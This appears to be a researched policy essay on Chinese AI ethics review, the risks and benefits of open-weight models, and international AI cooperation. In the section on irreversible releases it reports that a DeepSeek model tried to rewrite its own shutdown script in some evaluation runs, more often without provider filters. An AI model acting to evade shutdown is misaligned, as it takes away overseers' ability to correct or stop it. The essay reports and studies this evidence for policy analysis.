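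Systems that already have to go through registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI can skip the expert review if that process covers ethics. In its explanation of the Measures, the industry ministry presents this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. But the second kind of project on the list closely resembles the services that already have to file because they can influence public opinion. Internet regulators, whose main concern has been political content, may therefore provide the outside check for many of these projects, instead of a panel that includes ethicists.

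Companies also have a reason to maintain an ethics committee because, according to the law firm Zhong Lun, having an active one has become a vital criterion for registering an algorithm.

The Measures cover the five values in "For Humanity" unevenly. Privacy is one of the six review criteria, and it replaced intellectual property in the list of general principles after the public draft. Dignity helps define which projects need review. Rights appear mainly as the right to life. Autonomy is partly covered by the requirement that users can control the system and intervene in it. The Measures mention public order but not freedom. Introducing the draft, CSET said one purpose of the review was to ensure that AI does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order".

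### An invented example

A hypothetical company of 80 people in Chengdu plans an app called Banban, whose AI character remembers its users' lives and talks to them every evening. The company has no ethics committee, so it applies to a service centre. The table shows the six criteria and what reviewers might ask about the app.

| Criterion | What reviewers check under the Measures | Possible question about Banban |
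|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Social or scientific value, and risks that are reasonable for the benefits | Do lonely users feel better after three months, or do they only open the app more often? |
| Fairness | Choice of training data, and safeguards against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Does the character push paid gifts at the users who are most attached to it? |
| Controllability | Robustness, users' ability to intervene, and plans for monitoring and emergencies | Can users pause the character or erase its memory, and who steps in if someone mentions suicide? |
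| Transparency | Disclosure of purpose, workings and risks | Do users know why the character messages them at midnight? |
| Accountability | Logs that make every stage traceable | Can the company find out which version of the model wrote a harmful reply? |
| Privacy | Protection of data during collection, storage and use | Do intimate conversations become training data? |

Two of the criteria conflict here, because the company has to keep detailed logs to trace a harmful reply, and those logs would contain some of the most private things its users write. The Measures do not rank the criteria, so the reviewers have to decide how much the company should log and how long it should keep the logs.

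On day 26 the reviewers find that the company plans to reward the model during training for keeping conversations going. They require changes and a second review. They are satisfied once the company instead rewards the model for users' reported well-being, limits messages at night and arranges for trained staff to take over in a crisis.

They still have to decide whether Banban belongs on the list for expert review. It could strongly affect users' emotions, but a phone app may not be a "human–machine integration system". In the 2023 list, the corresponding item came straight after brain implants, so the drafters may have had closer physical integration in mind. If Banban counts, expert review adds up to 30 days. With two rounds of ordinary review, the whole process could take three months, plus the time the company needs for its changes. Banban can skip expert review if its filing as a generative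 AI service already covers ethics.

Suppose the company later decides to offer Banban to 15-year-olds. That changes the risks, so the company has to report the decision to the service centre, which may require a new review. If nobody reports it, the centre might not find out until its next check, six or 12 months after the last one.

The company behind Soul, a social app with AI companions, set up an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026).

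### The 2026 pilot programme

The industry ministry launched a pilot of AI ethics review on 9 May 2026, in provinces with existing national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks that prompted it. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), each province would nominate one or two cities, which would set up committees and service centres and try out the procedure from 1 June to 30 November. Provincial authorities would carry out at least three expert reviews. The pilot was also meant to produce more than five technical standards, a database of ethical risk cases and software tools for reviewers.

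At a press conference on 26 August, the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities and that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, according to the *Beijing News*. The article does not give the number of reviews or refusals. The pilot ended on 30 November, and the cities must send the ministry summary reports, but no results seem to have been published by early December.

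Cities that perform well receive publicity, funding and favourable policies, which could also distort what they report. A city can easily show that it has set up a centre and written a standard, but a refusal might look like a failure to support local industry.

### Principles, practice and in-house committees

In 2021, MERICS found a large gap between China's ethical principles and what companies and officials did. Few companies had turned their commitments into procedures. One exception was Megvii, a facial recognition company with an ethics committee. But one of the foreign members Megvii listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything. Companies that published ethical codes were also selling facial recognition and ethnic analysis tools to the police. MERICS added that such gaps exist in other countries too.

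The 2026 Measures address part of this criticism by giving China a procedure with deadlines and a power to refuse. Wu Qi of the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, says in Zhu Yanran's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (2026) that the Measures aim to turn principles into institutional oversight from start to finish. But some Chinese experts still see a gap. In November 2026, at the founding of China's first national society for the ethics of science and technology, the economist Jiang Xiaojuan argued that the field has consensus but lacks action. According to the *Science and Technology Daily*, Jiang explained that ethical principles are hard to apply because they come without concrete measures.

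Wei Yiming, who chairs the industry ministry's expert committee on ethics, wants to translate principles into indicators that engineers can measure. This would work well for some of the criteria, since a committee can check whether a recruitment model's error rate is higher for women or how long an emergency handover takes. It would work badly for dignity, because a company could pass every numerical test with a product that humiliates people.

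A harder problem is that many committees belong to the organisations they judge. Most of their members work for the organisation that wants the product. The rules require committees to be independent and members with a conflict of interest to step aside, but they set no minimum number of outsiders. A committee of six employees and one outsider would therefore seem to comply, even though the employees could always outvote the outsider.

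In-house review has the advantage that colleagues understand the system and can object while it is still easy to change, whereas an outside inspector might see it only when it is finished. Medical research has relied on committees inside hospitals for decades, but Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, says in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026) that the competence of Chinese review committees is uneven, and that researchers must follow what was approved instead of complying only on paper. Liu recommends hiring independent advisers where committee members lack the expertise.

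Service centres avoid the problem of employees judging their employer, but they create another because they can earn money both from advising a company and from reviewing its projects. The Measures forbid a centre from doing both the first review and the expert review of the same project, but they do not forbid it from reviewing a project it has advised on. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* reports that a research arm of the industry ministry is planning a centre that would do both advising and reviewing. The ministry is also responsible for helping the industry grow.

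The Measures have no penalties of their own, so enforcement depends on other laws. Under the 2023 rules, authorities can punish organisations that skip a review, forge documents or go beyond what a committee approved. Organisations must also register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report every year. These reports go to the government, and the rules do not require anyone to publish decisions.

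### How Western checks compare

The nearest European equivalent is the AI Act's conformity assessment, which is mostly self-assessment for the listed uses. On paper, China's procedure is more independent, since even an in-house committee must include an outsider and some projects need a second review. It also starts earlier, and a committee can refuse a plan because its purpose is bad.

The European check is more predictable. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) notes that China's list of high-risk projects only triggers an extra review and, unlike the EU's, is not a formal classification. Its definitions are also broader and based more on principles. A European company that makes recruitment software can find its product in the EU's AI Act, while the makers of Banban would have to ask whether China's list covers theirs. European requirements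 also explicitly protect fundamental rights, including rights that people can assert against public authorities.

American companies have mostly relied on voluntary ethics boards, which can advise against a project but cannot stop it. In 2022, nine members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones that most of the board had opposed. The public learned that they objected. A Chinese committee, by contrast, has the legal power to stop a project but no duty to tell the public when it does.

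A closer American parallel is the review board that must approve federally funded research on human subjects. These boards are usually part of a university or hospital and need only one outside member, so objections to in-house committees also apply in the United States. However, the boards do not cover most commercial AI development.

### What evidence would show that review works

Published decisions would be the most useful evidence. The industry ministry could remove company names and trade secrets from the pilot cities' reports and release the number of applications, approvals, required changes and refusals, with reasons. The reasons would also help show whose values count. If committees mostly sent projects back over discrimination, manipulation or privacy, the review would be protecting individuals, whereas mostly citing public order would support MERICS's interpretation.

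Companies may drop their worst ideas before applying, so a low refusal rate would not prove that committees approve plans without real scrutiny. The changes committees require would be more informative, particularly if readers could compare the plans before and after. The rate at which expert panels overturn a committee's preliminary approval would also help, but ten provinces with the minimum of three expert reviews each would produce only 30 cases, too few to estimate that rate well.

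An experiment could test whether in-house committees miss flaws that independent panels catch. Researchers would write 40 realistic applications, half with a serious flaw such as a companion app that rewards dependence, and give each one to in-house committees, service centres and independent panels. Senior managers would need to cooperate so that the in-house committees believed the applications came from their own company and that its money was at stake. The objection to in-house committees would be much weaker if they caught about as many flaws as the independent panels. If they caught far fewer, regulators would have good reason to require a majority of outsiders.

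## Whether open sharing lowers risk

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* address who profits from AI through "Open and Share". Ethics committees can refuse harmful projects, but they don't control who benefits from the rest. If a few firms own the best models and the data behind them, they can set prices, neglect poorer regions and cut customers off. Open sharing counts as a way to reduce risk because it makes monopoly, unequal access and dependence on a few suppliers less likely.

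Critics of openness mostly worry about what criminals could do with a powerful model. Releasing a model openly can raise this risk while lowering another, so the two sides are often weighing different harms.

### Four kinds of sharing

"Open" can describe platforms, model weights, data or benefits.

| What people share | Example | Harm it mainly addresses | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | A site where any developer can find models, tools and computing power | A few firms controlling the means of building AI | The platform's owner can become a new monopolist |
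| Weights | The trained parameters of a model, free to download and modify | Dependence on a supplier that can raise prices or withdraw a service | Large models need expensive hardware |
| Data | Speech recordings in a minority language | Data monopolies, and products that ignore small groups of users | Data can expose personal information |
| Benefits | A free diagnostic service for rural clinics | Unequal access | The provider keeps control |

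A company can share the benefits of its model without releasing the weights, for example by offering clinics a free service, but the clinics then depend on it completely. Open weights remove that dependence, since nobody can take back a model that the clinics have already downloaded. This advantage mattered in June 2026, when American restrictions on Anthropic's best models meant that anyone who had built a product on them suddenly needed a replacement. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* connects those restrictions with the appeal of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released just afterward.

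Open weights are of limited help to small users because some open models are too large to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory. A rural clinic would have to rent the model from a cloud company, but it would still benefit from the open weights because several cloud companies can host the same model and compete on price.

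The Beijing principle "Open and Share" mentions platforms and benefits but not model weights, so someone could accept it in full and still oppose releasing a dangerous model's weights. In July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the world to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open-weight releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the phrase comes from the 2017 national plan, which predates large language models, and that Xi's next point was about security and control.

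### The case for openness

In *Open-Source AI* (2025), Jia Kai, Zhao Jing, Fu Hongyu and colleagues give the fullest Chinese argument for open models. They say competition to build ever larger models raises the cost of competing until only a few oligarchs remain, who make slow progress in secret. Open models let others contribute, for instance by finding cheaper designs or adapting a model to a particular industry. Jia and colleagues see this cooperation as the main value of open AI, whereas the older open-source software movement put users' freedom first.

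State media make a similar argument about countries. People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026) asks whether AI should be a tool for monopoly or a public good, and cites more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models as evidence of their reach. That exceeds the world's population, so the figure must include many repeated and automated downloads.

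Openness can also help with safety directly, because outsiders can examine a model without asking its developer. They can study its internal workings, retrain it, and repeat tests years after the developer has moved on to newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody will find harmful flaws. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training data and code, so outsiders may see that a model behaves badly but be unable to find out why.

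Governments need open weights less than academics do. The British and American AI institutes published their joint tests of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They had also tested American closed models with the safeguards switched off. Independent groups do not have such access. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish a hacking benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks, so SaferAI could measure its capabilities. This supports the case for openness in research, but the lack of refusals is a worry for everyone else.

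Chinese developers are unsure about the safety benefit. Jia and colleagues surveyed 1,136 participants in open-source AI through ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. Only 61% thought openness helped with safety at least sometimes, while over 70% supported each of the other five proposed benefits, such as faster innovation. Better control of safety risks was the most common reason for choosing a closed model, at 43%, although 32% gave it as a reason for choosing an open one. These doubts are stronger evidence than the same doubts from a rival would be, since the participants had joined an open-source community, mostly because they believed in openness, and some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which releases open models.

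### What a developer cannot take back

A company that finds a dangerous fault in a closed model can fix it for everyone overnight, or withdraw the model. If the model was released openly, the company can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Websites that host the model can delete their copies, which will deter casual users but not people who already have the files.

Safeguards are also much weaker once people can run a model themselves. Some are separate programs on the provider's servers that block dangerous requests, and these do not come with the download. The developer trains others into the model, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can undo this training. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation through prompts better than other Chinese open models, but noted that this matters little when users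 host the model themselves and can get around the safeguards.

One evaluation shows how much a provider's filters can affect a model's behaviour. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng Qian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to test its V4-Pro model. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them. People who download the model get the version without filters. The tests may exaggerate how often this would happen in real use, but the difference is a good reason to test open models without their filters.

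### What Framework 2.0 says about open models

The Chinese government has generally supported open models, but its experts have acknowledged these dangers. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260's non-binding Framework 2.0 of September 2025 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. China Daily (2025) reports that the preface lists reasons for updating the Framework after only a year, including efficient open models that had made AI much easier to deploy.

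The drafters warned that a defect in an open model can spread to every product companies build on it, and that criminals can use open models to train "malicious models". Their countermeasure is stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. Assessment helps with the first risk, since a company that knows a model is flawed can avoid building on it, but it does almost nothing about the second, because criminals can misuse a model that has no flaws.

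The Framework also recommends a more useful measure, keeping sensitive material on weapons out of training data. Users cannot easily add knowledge that a model never had. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering training data prevented harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers added afterwards. Filtering probably works less well for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

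### How capable the open models are

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the best public evidence on a very large Chinese release. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in browser software that the model had to learn to exploit.

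| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Flaws exploited with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so one success in ten attempts suggests a danger to small, badly protected organisations more than to a bank.

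Chinese open models then improved quickly. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June and Kimi K3 scored 32% in July. In August, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 54% in the company's own tests, against 78% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws and had not intended its ability to exploit them to rise so much. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay gave chosen security partners time to look for problems, but stronger safeguards are of limited use when users can remove them.

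### How much risk a release adds

A capable open model adds little danger if criminals could already do the same things without it. Researchers call the added danger its marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. This is the right quantity to estimate, but it depends heavily on what people would use instead.

OpenAI compared its first recent open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, with other models before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. On that evidence, releasing one more open model made little difference to the risk because other companies had already released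 similar ones. Each release therefore made the next one easier to justify.

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up. If each of ten releases made a serious attack 5% more likely than before, no single increase would look alarming, but together they would make an attack 63% more likely.

CAISI and its British partner disabled the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. A criminal would usually face those safeguards, but would face none on a modified copy of Kimi K3. The table therefore shows how far the open model lags in ability, but probably understates how useful it would be to a criminal compared with the closed models.

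Research does not yet provide a reliable figure for how much risk open-weight models add. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk relative to closed models as unclear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

DeepSeek has nevertheless built its release policy on such comparisons. It published the policy on 3 December 2026, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek assigns a tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

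- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after standard checks.
- **L2:** it equals or exceeds the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. Release requires further analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee.
- **L3:** it equals or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety below its "red lines", or keep the weights private.

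Before opening any model, DeepSeek also tests it without the filters that run on the company's servers. This is more specific than anything in Framework 2.0 about open models, and it shows that a company can support openness and still make exceptions.

The weakness of DeepSeek's risk levels is that they depend on how its models compare with others. If a less careful competitor releases a stronger model, DeepSeek's model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The same happens at the top of the scale as closed models improve. Fixed red lines would limit this problem, but DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analysis. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee includes managers and staff from the product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek invites outside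 experts only when it considers them necessary. The objections to in-house ethics committees apply here too.

### The West is divided too

The EU's AI Act relaxes some rules for open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and instructions under a free licence can skip much of the technical documentation, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Free and open-source systems are mostly outside the Act unless they fall under its bans, high-risk rules or transparency duties. Like DeepSeek's tiers, the Act favours openness for ordinary models but not for the most capable ones.

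The American government has supported open weights under both parties. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, weighed their marginal risks and benefits in a report that includes *Public Safety*, and recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. Yet the leading American companies keep their best models closed, and Webster notes that they mostly keep their older ones closed too.

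Some American analysts want to treat open and closed models equally, but not Chinese and American ones. Just Security published a proposal for common tests that any model could pass, whether open or closed, American or foreign. Its premise is that, on present evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. The approach is reasonable if the tests measure real weaknesses, such as hidden backdoors. But another proposed criterion, "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", has much less to do with whether a model is safe to release openly.

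### The distillation dispute

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly distill their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their outputs to build competing products.

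In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly already defended distillation as a standard technique. That answers the claim that distillation is improper in general, but not the claim that companies broke the terms they had agreed to. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) also reports a disagreement about how important distillation is. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

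Public evidence about particular models is thin. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, but Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) treats the claim as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because a model that learns from another's answers would learn little about tasks the other refuses. But Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score with further training in simulated workspaces, so distillation is unlikely to fully explain how well or badly these models hack.

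If the American accusation of copying is right, it weakens the case for both closed and open models. Closed models would offer less protection than their makers suggest, because their abilities would soon reappear in open models without the safeguards. Open models would still depend on the few suppliers they are supposed to free people from, and might improve more slowly if those suppliers stopped the copying.

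### Who gains from openness

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release weights. Webster lists publicity, investment, talent and customers for Chinese cloud services. A shortage of advanced chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model, and open weights let other people supply the hardware. Open weights also earn the Chinese government goodwill abroad and put pressure on American rivals' prices. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has opened some of its best ones. DeepSeek's success is a more likely explanation for that change than a principle from 2019.

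Beijing's support for open sharing also has limits. In July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. According to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would apply to transferring the technology abroad but not to foreigners' use of online services. The tighter control would therefore fall on technology transfer, the form of sharing that reduces dependence on Chinese suppliers. The same account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly, so the proposal looks more like a licensing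 system than a ban.

American companies have the opposite incentives because they sell access to closed models, and free competitors reduce what they can charge. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with advanced hacking skills would greatly accelerate the threat. He may well be right, but OpenAI would also profit if governments agreed with him. Neither side's motives settle who is correct, but they are a reason to check the evidence from both carefully.

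### What would settle the matter

A randomised trial could measure how much open models increase the risk of one kind of misuse, hacking. Researchers would ask 150 people with basic programming skills to break into a simulated network. A third would have only the internet, a third a closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third an open model without safeguards. With 50 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 45%. If people with the open model did no better than those with the closed one, the misuse objection to open sharing would be much weaker for hacking at that skill level.

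Investigators could also record which models attackers use. If most attackers used stolen accounts for closed models, keeping weights private would prevent less harm than its supporters expect. If attacks rose soon after major open releases and investigators found modified copies of those models, that would strongly suggest that keeping weights private prevents at least as much harm as they expect. This evidence would always be incomplete because attackers hide their tools.

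The benefits of open sharing need measuring too. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, finds few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models, so it infers them from research on open science and open-source software. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing markets with and without strong open models on prices, the number of companies hosting each model and the services available in poorer regions. To measure safety benefits, they could count the serious flaws that outsiders found only because they had the weights, and the users who installed the corrections.

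Z.ai could contribute now by publishing what its partners found during the two-week delay of GLM-5.3. If they found serious problems that Z.ai could fix before release, other developers would have good reason to delay their own releases in the same way. If they found problems that nobody could fix in an open model, Z.ai should explain why it thought the release was still worth the risk.

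## Harmony and cooperation in governance

A powerful model released by a company in Beijing or San Francisco affects people in other countries, and no government can manage the consequences alone. Chinese authors therefore want governments to cooperate, and they often describe this cooperation as harmony (和谐).

### Harmony without sameness

Harmony in this sense leaves room for disagreement. In the *Analects*, Confucius praises people who seek harmony without becoming the same (和而不同), and thinks less of those who copy others but still fail to get along with them. Another classical text compares harmony to a soup, which needs ingredients that taste different.

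Chinese documents apply the idea of harmony to people and machines as well as to countries. The first of the 2019 national principles, in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’*, includes "human-machine harmony". The principles, as published by China Daily, also call for an international framework with broad consensus, but with "full respect" for each country's practices. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of using AI to cultivate "a garden of civilizations", according to China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). Josef Gregory Mahoney, a politics professor in Shanghai, argues in Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026) that AI can help cultures preserve their knowledge instead of merging them into one. Mahoney gives the example of small cultural institutions in Latin America that digitise their collections with shared computing power.

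In practice, harmony without uniformity would mean that governments agree on a few common aims and keep their own rules for the rest. For example, a chatbot could give different advice on caring for an ageing parent in Nigeria, France and China, while all three countries agreed that it must not help anyone build a bomb.

### What the Beijing drafters ask for

The "Harmony and Cooperation" principle in the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* calls for joint work across disciplines, sectors and borders to prevent a "malicious AI race", share experience of governing AI, and cope with AI's effects through a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis".

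Symbiosis, a biological term for different species living closely together, here means living together to mutual benefit. Zhu traces the phrase to the traditional idea of harmony. When the Principles came out, Zeng Yi told China Daily that only coordination "on a global scale" could produce AI that benefits both humanity and nature. A later Chinese text, *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, predicts "intelligent lives" that equal or surpass human intelligence and concludes that the human-centred vision of AI needs refining before they arrive.

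The AI race is the more urgent issue for governance today. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the rivalry between the United States and China to the Cold War. The Beijing AI Principles do not explain when a race becomes malicious, but a reasonable reading is that this happens when competitors drop precautions they would all prefer to keep.

Suppose two companies can each test a new model fully or rush it out. If both test, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1, because accidents frighten customers away. If only one rushes, it takes the market and gains 4, while the other gains 0. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if both tested than if both rushed.

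Goodwill alone does not change those numbers. If outsiders catch a rushed launch with probability p, and the penalty is c, rushing is worthwhile only when p × c is less than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter rushing, which is more than the gain from winning the market. Companies that compete year after year can also retaliate against a rival that cheats, but only if they notice. An agreement against a malicious race therefore needs somebody who can see what companies are doing and a way to penalize cheating enough to deter it, and the Beijing principle provides neither.

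### Harmony at UNESCO

Zeng also took the idea to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, as a member of the expert group working on its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. According to Zhu, who relies on an account by Tian, Zeng proposed harmonious symbiosis as one of the core values. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, but other representatives could not accept the terms "harmony" and "a community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体). The final draft instead uses "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", and all 193 member states adopted it in 2021.

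Zhu does not report who objected or why. The objection to the second term is easy to understand, since it is one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans, and a diplomat who accepted it would have been endorsing another government's programme. The term also appears in the preamble to the Beijing Principles, in an older English translation, "a community of common destiny". "Harmony" had political associations too, because Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, had made "harmonious society" a party slogan.

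The proposal lost its name, and it also seems to have lost Zeng's concern with AI systems that might one day have minds of their own. The passage that Zhu cites as retaining Zeng's idea requires that AI not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. AI appears there only as a possible threat to the others.

The concern for nature and coexistence survived. Tian reports that experts from various countries saw this as a real inclusion of non-Western values in a global agreement. The new wording also added "just", which gives a mistreated person grounds for complaint even when the society around them is peaceful. Governments could evidently agree on much of the content once they dropped the disputed words. However, this is only Tian's account. The successive drafts and the delegations' written comments would show which governments rejected which term,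 and whether they objected to the idea or only to the slogan.

### Does harmony silence people?

Critics worry that harmony puts collective interests above individual ones and makes anyone who complains look like the problem. Jiang's account of Chinese ethics supports the first concern. On the second, Chinese internet users have joked for years that a deleted post "has been harmonised" (被和谐). Zhu quotes Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, who wrote that the public and the government "do not welcome so much the intellectuals who criticize the problems" in society. Censors later suppressed Lao's article.

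TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) made a similar criticism of the Beijing Principles soon after their release. It said that the drafters had probably written in good faith, but that the text was hard to take seriously when Chinese policy gave so little weight to limiting the state's power over individuals or to giving people of all races the same rights.

Defenders of harmony can reply that the critics are describing sameness, which Confucius contrasted with harmony. The classical passage about soup argues for dissent, saying that a good minister points out flaws in a plan the ruler likes, and that a minister who only agrees is adding water to water. Defenders can also point out that the 2019 national principle on harmony includes respect for human rights, and that every legal system sometimes puts the public first, for example in a quarantine.

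This is a good defence of the idea but does little to justify how officials use it. Even in the soup passage, the ruler decides what to do with the minister's objection. Somebody has to judge when criticism has become disharmony, and in China the state judges this when it is the one being criticised.

Official texts also grant the right to differ mainly to countries. "Full respect" for national practices protects a government from foreign pressure, but it does not protect a citizen who objects to that government's surveillance. If another country takes up the citizen's case, the citizen's government can accuse it of disrespect. Harmony would be much easier to defend as a concept if the documents that invoke it also gave individuals an effective way to complain.

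### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China now has an international organisation built on these ideas. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), together with a thirteen-point action plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Chinese Consulate General in Sydney, 2023) had already called for countries to build consensus through dialogue. Chinese scholars had made similar suggestions. *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers) discusses an article by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, who wanted China to set up regional organisations for large AI models, share training data and technology through them, and so counter an American-led alliance of democracies.

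Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed at the end of July, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, which made China the first country to do so. By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai. The ministry still described the organisation as being in preparation.

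The 38 founding members equal about a fifth of the UN's membership, and the published lists don't include the United States or any member of the European Union. The conference that followed the signing drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of those represented were not founders either. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said at the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

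China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and adheres to the "people-centered principle". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organisation's objectives. The ministry's summary of the agreement mentions no power to inspect developers, issue binding rules or penalise members. It also gives no budget and no formula for members' contributions.

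China has made the funding pledges so far in its own name. Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thirty countries are to get MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. If China also pays most of WAICO's costs, other members will find it harder to overrule China.

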